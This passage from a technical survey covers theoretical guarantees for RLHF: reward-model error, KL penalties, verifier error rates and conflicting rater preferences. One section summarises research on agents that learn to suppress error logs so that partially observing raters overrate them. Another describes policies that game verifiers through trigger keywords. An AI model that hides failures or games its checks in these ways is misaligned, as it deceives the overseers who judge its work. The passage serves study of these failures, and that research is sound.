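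Fluri and colleagues also prove, conversely, that D is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and D gives that policy's responses a total probability below ε. A reward model could overrate those responses while barely raising its average error. In some problems no D is safe. Suppose ε = 0.01 and there are 101 policies with a regret of at least L that share no responses. The probabilities D gives to their responses add up to at most 1, so at least one policy's responses must have a total probability below 0.01, which makes D unsafe. Fluri and colleagues think this is common, because a chatbot can give the same harmful answer in many styles, such as in different languages or with a cat emoji in place of every space.

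For training without a penalty, D is safe if and only if it satisfies a list of linear inequalities. Their coefficients depend on r*, so nobody can run this test on a real model.

### A rare answer with a high score

A KL penalty makes this failure harder to produce but does not rule it out. Fluri and colleagues prove that a small enough error ε guarantees a policy better than the reference model, unless the reference model is already optimal for the regularised objective. But they also prove that RLHF with a KL penalty is unsafe whenever each prompt has a bad response that the reference model gives rarely enough.

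Suppose the reference model almost always refuses a dangerous request, which has a true reward of 1, and gives a harmful answer with a small probability p, which has a true reward of 0. The reward model scores refusals correctly but overrates the harmful answer. Without a penalty, any score above 1 makes the optimal policy give the harmful answer every time. With β = 0.1, the score must be higher:

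| Probability p under the reference model | Score at which the trained policy gives the harmful answer half the time | Average reward error |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.69 | 0.0017 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.38 | 0.0000024 |
| 10⁻¹² | 3.76 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |

The amount by which the reward model must overrate the answer grows only with β · log(1/p), while the effect of that overrating on the average error shrinks almost in proportion to p. Measuring the error in preference probabilities, as RLHF does, makes the overrating even harder to detect. A probability can be wrong by at most 1, so this answer adds at most about 2p to the average error, however high its score.

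Clipping r̂ to the range of the true reward would prevent this failure, because the harmful answer could score no higher than a refusal. It would not have helped against the fakes in the best-of-N section, because their score of 1 was already within that range.

These are worst-case results. A single bad reward model makes D unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it, and Fluri and colleagues don't say how often real training produces one. The results also assume that the policy is exactly optimal. A training run that samples ten million responses will almost certainly not draw one with a probability of 10⁻¹², so it cannot reinforce that response unless other updates first make it more likely.

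### Heavy-tailed errors

In the table, the harmful answer needs a higher score the rarer it is. The protection from a KL penalty therefore depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error X, which varies over the reference model's responses. X is heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

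In other words, large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential.

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, there are policies with an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. To build one, choose a threshold t and raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t. This adds about c or more to the expected proxy reward. The table shows the price in nats for c = 10:

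| Threshold t | Share of responses above it | KL divergence if P(X > x) = 1/x³ | KL divergence if P(X > x) = e^(−x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When r̂ has a heavy tail, a policy can achieve the same gain in average r̂ with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, so the regularised objective has no maximum however large the penalty β is. If the true reward is light-tailed, as any bounded reward is, its average barely changes when the KL divergence is close to zero. The policy can therefore score very high on r̂ while being essentially no better than the reference model.

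Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result. If the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then expected true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. Light tails alone are not quite enough. The tails must fall faster than every exponential, because with a tail of e^(−x) the objective already has no maximum once β is 1 or less. They concede that independence seems not to hold in practice. For example, an error that favours length is correlated with quality whenever longer answers tend to be better or worse.

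In tests of an actual reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, the scores on 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, so light-tailed. Its scores on random strings of tokens didn't clearly show whether the tail was light or heavy. A search for high-scoring token sequences found nothing dangerous either. Using the best one 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the original policy and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

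This is reassuring about those reward models, but the tests measure the tail of r̂, while the theorem on true reward concerns the tail of the error, r̂ − r*, which nobody can observe. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed r̂ would be unusual if r* and the error were both heavy-tailed. A light tail also does not rule out moderate errors, which are enough to cause the failure in the previous example.

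### Treating means as ends

The errors discussed so far could come from too little data on rare responses, but another kind remains even with unlimited data. People often choose something for what it leads to. For example, someone who dislikes vegetables may pick them over ice cream for their health. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies what happens when a reward model treats such choices as evidence of what people want for its own sake.

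The example has three states. An agent waits in a common state with reward 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability. Success leads to an instrumental state with reward −1. From there the agent can stay or move to the goal, which has a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. The agent should maximise its average reward per step.

With M = 50 and a 1% chance of leaving the common state, a full cycle lasts 102 steps on average and earns 49, or 0.48 per step. Suppose r̂ is correct except that it gives the instrumental state +0.5 instead of −1. Staying there forever earns 0.5 per step under r̂, slightly more than the 0.495 from continuing the cycle. The optimal policy for r̂ therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. The good policy spends only one step in 102 in the instrumental state, so the average error of r̂ on data from that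 policy is 0.015, on a scale that runs from −1 to 50.

Marklund and colleagues define conflation as a proxy that mixes r* with the optimal value function V*, which includes expected future rewards. With these numbers, a mixture with just over 3% V* is enough to cause the failure. Their first theorem is that, in this example, any fixed degree of conflation leads to the worst policy if M is large enough and leaving the common state is hard enough.

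The second theorem shows how conflation can arise from comparisons. Suppose people judge a short stretch of behaviour by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends, but the learner assumes that they count only the rewards. If the comparisons are between single steps from the same state and link all the states together, the learner gets r̂ = V* plus a constant from unlimited data. The labels fit a Bradley-Terry model perfectly, but with V* in place of r*, so the sample-size bounds from the earlier sections could hold for V* instead of r*. In the three-state example, optimising this r̂ gives the worst policy for any M above about 1.01.

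Longer stretches reduce the share of V* in the mixture, but a share as small as 3% can still produce a bad policy. The theorems on bad policies cover only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures where the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and valuable but unrewarding ones are easy to revisit. A single reply to a single prompt has no states to revisit, so the concern applies mainly to agents and long conversations. For example, an assistant rewarded for each clarifying question might never answer the original question.

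Any such error is more harmful when the agent is more capable. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment and maximises r̂ exactly. Under their conditions, the agent does worse than a useless but harmless policy unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about r*. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so 100,000 comparisons supply at most 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes. They propose limiting the agent's capability, which under the same conditions gives good outcomes as well as safe ones.

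### Accurate rankings and slow training

A reward model can also fail because the policy learns from it too slowly. Razin and colleagues trace this to low reward variance, which means that the scores differ little across the responses the policy is likely to give. They prove that as this variance shrinks, the time needed for any fixed improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3.

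To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several reward models. A larger reward model, ArmoRM, served as the ground truth. They first put all scores on a common scale, because multiplying a reward by ten raises its variance a hundredfold.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
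| Trained on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mix | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training with a reward model that ranked responses perfectly but gave them scores close together raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass over the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, for an average of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation is weak evidence that accuracy hurts, because there were only about half a dozen reward models and one was built to have low variance.

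The advantage of high variance was also temporary. With longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Accuracy matters more for best-of-N sampling, which uses only the reward model's ranking of the samples.

### Experiments with a gold reward model

ArmoRM is itself a learned reward model. Using a learned reward model in place of r* goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

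The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the curves:

best-of-N: gold score = d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and confirmed it up to N = 60,000. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty made training stop earlier along the same curve, without improving the gold score at any given KL divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

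*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the second formula to methods such as DPO that don't train a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's judgements of which response is better in place of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model gold rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that

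gain in gold reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the minimum is the most that K nats of KL divergence can raise the mean of a normal distribution. The second term applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of them relevant, and the labels give no information about any other response. The gain therefore cannot exceed that from taking the best of 2pM random draws.

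A real reward model generalises to responses outside its data. The linear rewards that Zhu and colleagues studied, for instance, generalise from d weights to every response. The bound does not apply to such models, so support for it has to come from experiments. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%. A statistical test could not separate the first two. Either way, the returns diminish quickly, since √(log M) grows by 40% over that range while M grows by a factor of 500.

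Aouad and colleagues found the peak, the best N for each proxy, by looking at the oracle's gold scores, which a developer with only human comparisons does not have. They leave tests with human preferences and with actual policy training to future work.

With a gold model, researchers can measure every quantity in the theorems, including ε, coverage and regret. They can also vary the label noise, the amount of data or the size of the proxy and see what changes. If a method fails even when a single fixed function produced all the labels, its guarantee depends on more than clean labels.

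Success is harder to interpret. Write G(π) for a policy's expected gold score. The three-way split of the gap, with the gold model in the role of the proxy, gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − G(π*)] + [G(π*) − G(π̂)] + [G(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The experiment measures only the middle bracket. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long or confident answers, the policy can exploit this while its gold score rises. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot capture mismatches between labels and what people intend, as when a person approves of something that only appears right. They add that correlations between reward models might keep the results from carrying over to real settings.

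### Verifiers as near-oracles

For mathematics and code, a program can check the final answer, and this check is much closer to r* than a model of human taste is. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of how often such verifiers are wrong and how their errors affect training.

Programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting correct ones. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but they accept only 86% to 93% of the right answers, and on general science questions only 35% to 58%. Unit tests tend to err by accepting wrong code. On 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, an attacker in one study found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. Language models used as judges also tend to err by accepting wrong answers. On the MATH-500 benchmark, one accepted 33.6%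 of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones.

Unlike a reward model, a proof checker such as Lean establishes that a proof is correct. But the formal statement being proved may not accurately translate the intended problem.

The effect on a guarantee depends on whether the errors are random. Let f₊ be the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer and f₋ the chance that it rejects a right one. If these chances are the same for every response, then

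average verifier reward = f₊ + (1 − f₊ − f₋) · r*

As long as the verifier's false positive rate f₊ and false negative rate f₋ sum to less than 1, its expected reward ranks policies exactly as r* does, and the true gap is the measured gap divided by 1 − f₊ − f₋. With f₊ = 5% and f₋ = 10%, a measured gap of 0.085 is a true gap of 0.1. A theorem proved for the verifier's reward therefore also holds for r*, with a slightly larger constant. In a regularised objective, scaling the reward by 0.85 has the same effect as raising β from 0.1 to 0.118. This may be why Gupta and Joshi report that random errors lower final accuracy when there is a KL penalty, but mostly slow training down when there isn't.

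Experiments partly support this. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without reversals. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although the formula predicts at worst slower learning.

Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are far more harmful. In controlled arithmetic tasks, a verifier that wrongly accepted any response containing a certain keyword reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. With a different trigger, accuracy was 64.3%, and a trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect. With a language model as judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed into degenerate outputs that the judge accepted. The initial error rate poorly predicts these failures because a trigger can be rare at first. Fluri and colleagues describe the same failure with a reward model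 instead of a verifier.

Error rates also change during training. One verifier correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. It also wrongly rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. An error rate measured on a fixed test set may therefore no longer hold once the policy improves.

### Minimising the worst-case regret

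The pessimistic algorithm of Zhu and colleagues picks the policy with the best worst-case value over a set of possible rewards around r̂. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) instead minimises the worst-case regret, which is the gap in value between the policy and the best policy for the same possible reward.

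Suppose r̂ scores response A at 1.0 and response B at 0.8, and the absolute errors in the two scores add up to at most 0.5. Always choosing A risks a regret of 0.3, because B's true reward could be 1.3 while A's is 1.0. Choosing A 70% of the time and B 30% reduces the worst-case regret to 0.21, the lowest possible. The policy that maximises worst-case value chooses each response half the time, even though A scored higher. Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that if r̂ ranks the responses correctly, minimising worst-case regret gives at least as much true reward as maximising worst-case value.

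Their regret bound does not need a correct ranking:

regret ≤ 2ε · C_rel

Here ε is the size of the set, measured as an average error under a data distribution μ, and the comparator is the best policy within a given distance of the reference model. C_rel is the largest gap between the probabilities that the comparator and any plausible rival give to the same response, divided by that response's probability under μ. The new assumption is that r* lies inside the set. A developer who doesn't know the reward error cannot confirm this, and making the set larger to be safe weakens the bound. The bound also still depends on coverage, through C_rel. If a rival gives some response 10 percentage points more probability than the comparator does, and μ gives that response a probability of 0.001, then C_rel is at least 100. At ε = 0.01 the bound is then at least 2, which is vacuous for rewards between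 0 and 1.

The algorithm enlarges the set as the policy moves away from the reference model. The inequality that motivates this contains the average of exp(λ|r̂ − r*|) under the reference model, for a constant λ that the developer can choose. Wang, Liu and Blanchet treat this average as an unknown constant, but it would be infinite for the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues consider.

The experiments used a gold reward model to supply the missing knowledge. They used it on a small sample of prompts to set the initial size of the set, and to guide the choice of the other settings, but not in the policy updates. With Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct as the policy, the method reached a peak gold score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, a common policy-gradient method, and 0.79 for the worst-case-value method. Finding that peak also requires gold scores. The proxy and gold models were both versions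 of DeBERTa, an older language model, so they may well share errors.

### Calibrating on a small trusted set

A more direct fix is to use the true reward on a small set of prompts. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) combines several models by adding up their scores with adjustable weights, then chooses among sampled responses with probability proportional to the exponential of the total. It picks the weights that maximise the true reward on 200 prompts with known answers. HedgeTune, from the best-of-N section, is essentially the special case with one adjustable weight that cannot be negative.

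One experiment on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, paired a vision-language model with an artificial proxy whose accuracy could be set. When the proxy was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate for guessing, calibration gave it a negative weight, so a reliably wrong proxy improved the answers. Another experiment pooled the scores of four small language models on the GSM8K mathematics problems. When the weak Gemma-3-1B wrote the candidate answers, calibration gave by far the largest weight to Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four. The pooled score usually beat best-of-N with any single model's score, but added little when Phi-3.5-mini wrote the candidates.

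Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino prove no regret bound for this method, but held-out test accuracy still gives a simple guarantee. By Hoeffding's inequality, the policy's accuracy on the 1,119 held-out GSM8K problems is within about 4 percentage points of its accuracy on all similar problems, with 95% confidence. This guarantee requires correct labels and test prompts that resemble the ones users will send, but no assumption about r̂, coverage or realizability. It doesn't show how far the policy is from the best possible one.

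A small trusted set also cannot detect rare failures. If 200 responses contain no harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million, as in the second row of the refusal example, would take about three million labelled responses without a failure.

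## Whether there is one true reward to recover

A small trusted set works when somebody knows the right answers. For open-ended requests, people have to judge which responses are good, and the theorems assume that their judgments come from a single function r*. That assumption can fail in four ways. Several rewards may fit the same choices. Raters may not see everything that matters. People may disagree with one another, or prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Some choices may not express a preference at all.

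### What comparisons leave open

Several rewards often fit the same data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask whether all of these rewards would lead to the same optimal policy. If so, a developer who only wants that policy doesn't need to know which reward is true.

Bradley-Terry comparisons pass this test for single responses, because unlimited comparisons of every response determine r* up to the harmless constant per prompt described in the first section. For an agent that acts over many steps, comparisons of complete runs leave two further ambiguities. Reward can shift from one step to another, as long as the total for every run changes by the same amount, and steps that can never happen can have any reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that there are no others. Neither ambiguity affects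 the best policy in that environment, but the second can do harm if the developer uses the reward in another environment where those steps can happen.

The scale of the reward is less secure, because it comes entirely from raters' mistakes. If raters always chose the better response, the data would show only the order of the responses, and any reward with that order would fit. The order is enough to pick the best response, but not to weigh risks. Suppose an agent can either make a partial repair to a program, which is certain to succeed, or attempt a full repair that fails half the time. Failure has a reward of 0, a full repair 1 and a partial repair x. The agent should choose the partial repair if x is above 0.5, but the order implies only that x is between 0 and 1. The KL-regularised objective also depends on the scale, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

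The form of the noise also matters. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 99% preference implies a reward difference 4.2 times as large as a 75% preference does. With normally distributed noise, the ratio is 3.4. A gamble with a 20% chance of gaining the larger difference and an 80% chance of losing the smaller one is worth taking under the first model but not the second. More comparisons of the same two pairs would not show which model is right.

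### What raters cannot see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of what an agent did. These raters form a belief about the rest and choose between runs by the Bradley-Terry formula, using the return (total reward) they expect under that belief. Standard RLHF then learns how good each run looks to the raters.

In one of their examples, an agent has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. If the agent stops there, the total return is 1. Installing CUDA successfully brings the return to 11, and a failure with an error message in the log brings it to −4. The agent can also suppress error messages, in which case a failure leaves no trace in the log and the return is −5. Raters see only the log, so if it doesn't mention CUDA, they cannot tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure.

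The table gives expected returns for two cases. In the first, the installation succeeds 50% of the time, and raters who see a silent log think there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. In the second, it succeeds 10% of the time, and they think the chance is 90%.

| Action | True return, case 1 | As raters judge it | True return, case 2 | As raters judge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
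| Install and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

In the first case, RLHF trains the agent to hide its errors because raters value a silent log at −2 and a visible failure at −4. In the second case, the agent should stop, but suspicious raters would punish the silent log, so it attempts an installation that will probably fail and logs the result. Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, meaning that the agent gives up true return to look better.

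A policy's apparent return equals its true return plus the raters' average overestimate minus their average underestimate. If a policy looks better than the optimal one but is worse, raters must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. The proof covers every case where the policy that looks best is not truly optimal and the truly optimal policy does not look best. It assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

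More comparisons do not help, because they only make r̂ a more accurate estimate of how things look. In the first case, a perfect optimiser with unlimited labels still loses 0.5 compared with honest logging.

A developer who knew exactly what raters believe could try to correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues did this with simulated raters and found the best policy in three of four tests. They failed in the first case in the table and attribute their success in the second to luck. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so we can infer only an average of the two outcomes' values from the raters' choices. A reward that assigns an extremely high value to success with suppressed errors fits the data as well as the true reward does.

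### Preferences in a circle

Even raters who see everything may not share a reward. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward that matched all three majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

The result of Bradley-Terry training on these people's preferences depends on which pairs the developer happens to collect. If all three pairs are equally common, the three responses get equal rewards, and training leaves the reference model unchanged. If the data compare only A with B and B with C, A's reward is 0.69 higher than B's, and B's is 0.69 higher than C's. At β = 0.1, training then turns a reference model that gives each response equally often into a policy that gives A 99.9% of the time, although two thirds of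 people prefer C to A.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, without ties, a reward can agree with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. With three responses, randomly drawing the share of people who hold each of the six possible rankings produces a cycle about 6% of the time. For a panel of at least three people with randomly drawn rankings, they prove that the chance of a cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

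The second result is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. In its model, each response has a weight λ, and each person builds a ranking by repeatedly picking from the remaining responses at random, in proportion to their weights. A randomly chosen person then prefers response i to response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley-Terry model with log λ as the reward. A single reward therefore fits the population perfectly, and the cycles come from which people happen to be on a small panel. A cycle may also be harmless, as in Liu and colleagues' example where three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats them all.

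### One reward for many people

Disagreement causes trouble even without a cycle. With unlimited data and a separate reward for each response, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate against the other responses in the data equals its actual one. Raising a response's reward always raises its predicted rate, so the response with the highest average win rate gets the highest reward.

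Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The 60% majority prefers A to both B and C, so A's average win rate is 60%. B wins 40% of comparisons with A and all comparisons with C, for an average of 70%, so B gets the highest reward. Without C in the comparisons, A would have come first. B is defensible as a compromise that nobody ranks last, but the outcome depends on a response that nobody ranks first. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so chance differences in which responses are sampled can have a similar effect. Giving less weight to near-duplicates corrects this, though the developer must first decide what counts as a near-duplicate.

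*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward learning against two axioms from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if everybody prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of responses, and the reward class can express that ranking, the learned reward produces it. The paper proves that Bradley-Terry training with linear rewards violates both axioms, as does training with any other convex loss of the usual kind.

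The Pareto failure is more surprising, and a small version of their construction shows how it happens. Each response has two features, detail and accuracy. Everyone gives accuracy a weight of 0.1, but 60% of people give detail a weight of 1 and 40% give it −1. People compare three responses with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The majority ranks them in that order and the minority in reverse, so every comparison splits 60 to 40. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives detail a weight of 0.27 and accuracy a weight of exactly zero. If one response has 0.1 more accuracy and 0.005 less detail than another, everyone prefers it, but the learned reward ranks it lower.

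The full proof includes such a pair in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the two responses differ by a vanishing amount, so the unanimous votes barely affect the fit. The failure comes from the restricted reward class. With a separate reward for each response, Bradley-Terry training satisfies Pareto optimality but can still go against the majority, as in the example with A and B. Ge and colleagues construct a different rule that satisfies both axioms with linear rewards.

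For a divided population, r* can naturally be defined as the average of everyone's personal rewards, but comparisons do not determine this average. Suppose 20% of people value A above B by 5, and 80% value B above A by 1. The average favours A by 0.2. If each person chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, A wins only 41% of comparisons, and the fitted reward puts B ahead by 0.35. This happens because the logistic function flattens at large reward differences, so an intense preference counts for little more than a moderate one.

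*Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* argues more generally that pooled comparisons cannot identify what conflicting subgroups want, no matter how many comparisons are collected. But Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons from each person can reveal the whole distribution of preferences.

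Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the harm by dividing the highest achievable average reward by the average reward of the policy a method produces. They assume that personal rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose one option over another with probability σ(k · difference in reward), so a larger k means fewer mistakes. For large k, Bradley-Terry reward learning without a KL penalty can have a ratio of about k or more. No method that gets one comparison per person can guarantee a ratio below about k/2. At k = 10, this bound is about 5, so even the best method might achieve only about a fifth of the highest possible average. With a KL penalty, the ratio for RLHF can grow exponentially with k. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, examine RLHF with clipped rewards and reach a more favorable conclusion, calling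 it "a decent utilitarian aligner".

### Guarantees without a reward

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) do not use a reward in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They train a general preference model, which predicts choices directly, and aim for the Nash equilibrium from the section on regret bounds, a policy that no opponent can beat. For the circle of A, B and C, the equilibrium without a KL penalty gives each response a third of the time, and every opponent wins exactly half the comparisons. Liu and colleagues prove that if one response beats every other by a majority, the equilibrium always gives that response.

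The main theorem of Munos and colleagues concerns an algorithm called Nash-MD. After T steps, with a KL penalty of weight τ, its policy π_T satisfies

KL(π*_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1))

where π*_τ is the equilibrium of the penalised game. At τ = 0.1, bringing the bound down to 0.01 nats takes about 80,000 steps. At every step, the algorithm must compute the exact probability that each possible response beats the current opponent, and it must store a separate probability for each response. The proof therefore treats the preference function as known, much as other proofs treat r*. In their experiments, Munos and colleagues used a learned preference model and a neural network policy, which the theorem does not cover.

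Learning the preference function from comparisons, as in the online methods of Wu, Yang and colleagues, removes the need for an oracle that supplies it, but again requires assuming realizability, meaning that the model class contains the true preference function. The training data must also compare C with A for the model to learn that people prefer C. If raters miss hidden errors, the equilibrium policy will hide errors too.

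Like any win rate, the equilibrium doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. In the example with the intense minority, it always gives B and loses 0.2 in average reward. Halpern and colleagues offer a good defence, which is that the equilibrium achieves the limit of about k/2, so no other method that uses only these votes can guarantee a better average in the worst case. That guarantee still assumes that each person has a reward and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula.

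### Choices without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether raters have preferences to report. They draw on survey research going back to a 1964 study by Philip Converse, in which people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many had no opinion but answered anyway, and survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Other people form a preference on the spot, influenced by wording or order. Others have stable preferences but understand the question differently. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive.

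The evidence comes from two datasets in which people scored AI responses or the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 71% of repeat ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

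The less consistent half of the harm raters gave scores 13 points lower on average, perhaps partly because somebody who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, so the verdicts depend on who does the rating. That doesn't show that the consistent raters are right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the inconsistent ones would improve a reward model. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

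Pairwise choices can also be unreliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's recorded choices between two texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed.

The effect on a guarantee depends on the kind of inconsistency. Suppose raters choose at random 20% of the time and follow the Bradley-Terry formula otherwise. A reward difference of 3 is then estimated as 1.8, and a difference of 1 as 0.78. The order stays the same, but the larger difference shrinks more. If raters instead respond to wording, r̂ will reward that wording, as it rewarded length in the section on regret bounds. Where people have no preference at all, there is no r* to compare r̂ with.

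### A bound that holds for every r*

Theorists have a good reply to much of this. Many theorems hold for every r* in some class, so r* can stand for whichever standard in that class a reader cares about. Nobody has to know r* or believe there is only one. The best-of-N bound of Huang and colleagues, for instance, holds for any function with values in a fixed range. That function could be one person's judgement, the average over a population, or the verdict of experts who checked everything the agent did. Each choice has its own reward error ε and suboptimality gap, and the bound holds for all of them.

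Work on distortion applies the same idea to a whole population. Its ratio is the worst case over every set of personal rewards that could have produced the observed votes, so nobody has to know which set is real.

Disagreement still limits how accurate a single r̂ can be for everyone who shares it, regardless of data or computing power. If two people's standards differ by a root-mean-square 0.2 on the reference model's responses, their shared r̂ must be at least 0.1 away from one of them. With a coverage coefficient of 100, that error alone makes √C · ε vacuous for that person, as in the first section.

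The reply is weaker for theorems that derive ε from the number of comparisons. The bound by Zhu and colleagues holds for every linear r*, but only if r* also generated the labels through the Bradley-Terry formula. If raters see only a log file, the bound applies to how good the log looks, and relating that to what the agent did requires a separate argument.

A guarantee that holds for every reward helps least when the algorithm itself needs r*. The Transfer Q* theorem is such a guarantee, but the developer must supply the exact reward and a baseline model that is optimal for it.

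## Which assumptions reviewers object to

Most machine-learning research appears at conferences, where typically three to five reviewers list each submission's weaknesses and score it, and the authors can reply before the conference decides. ICLR, one of the largest conferences, publishes the reviews and replies on the website OpenReview, even for rejected papers, while NeurIPS publishes them mainly for accepted papers. These records could show whether reviewers notice when a theorem needs the exact reward or an optimal baseline model.

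Researchers have sorted the criticisms in hundreds of thousands of reviews by type, nearly always using a language model. These studies cover machine learning as a whole, so they cannot show which oracle assumption reviewers question most.

### Complaints across machine learning

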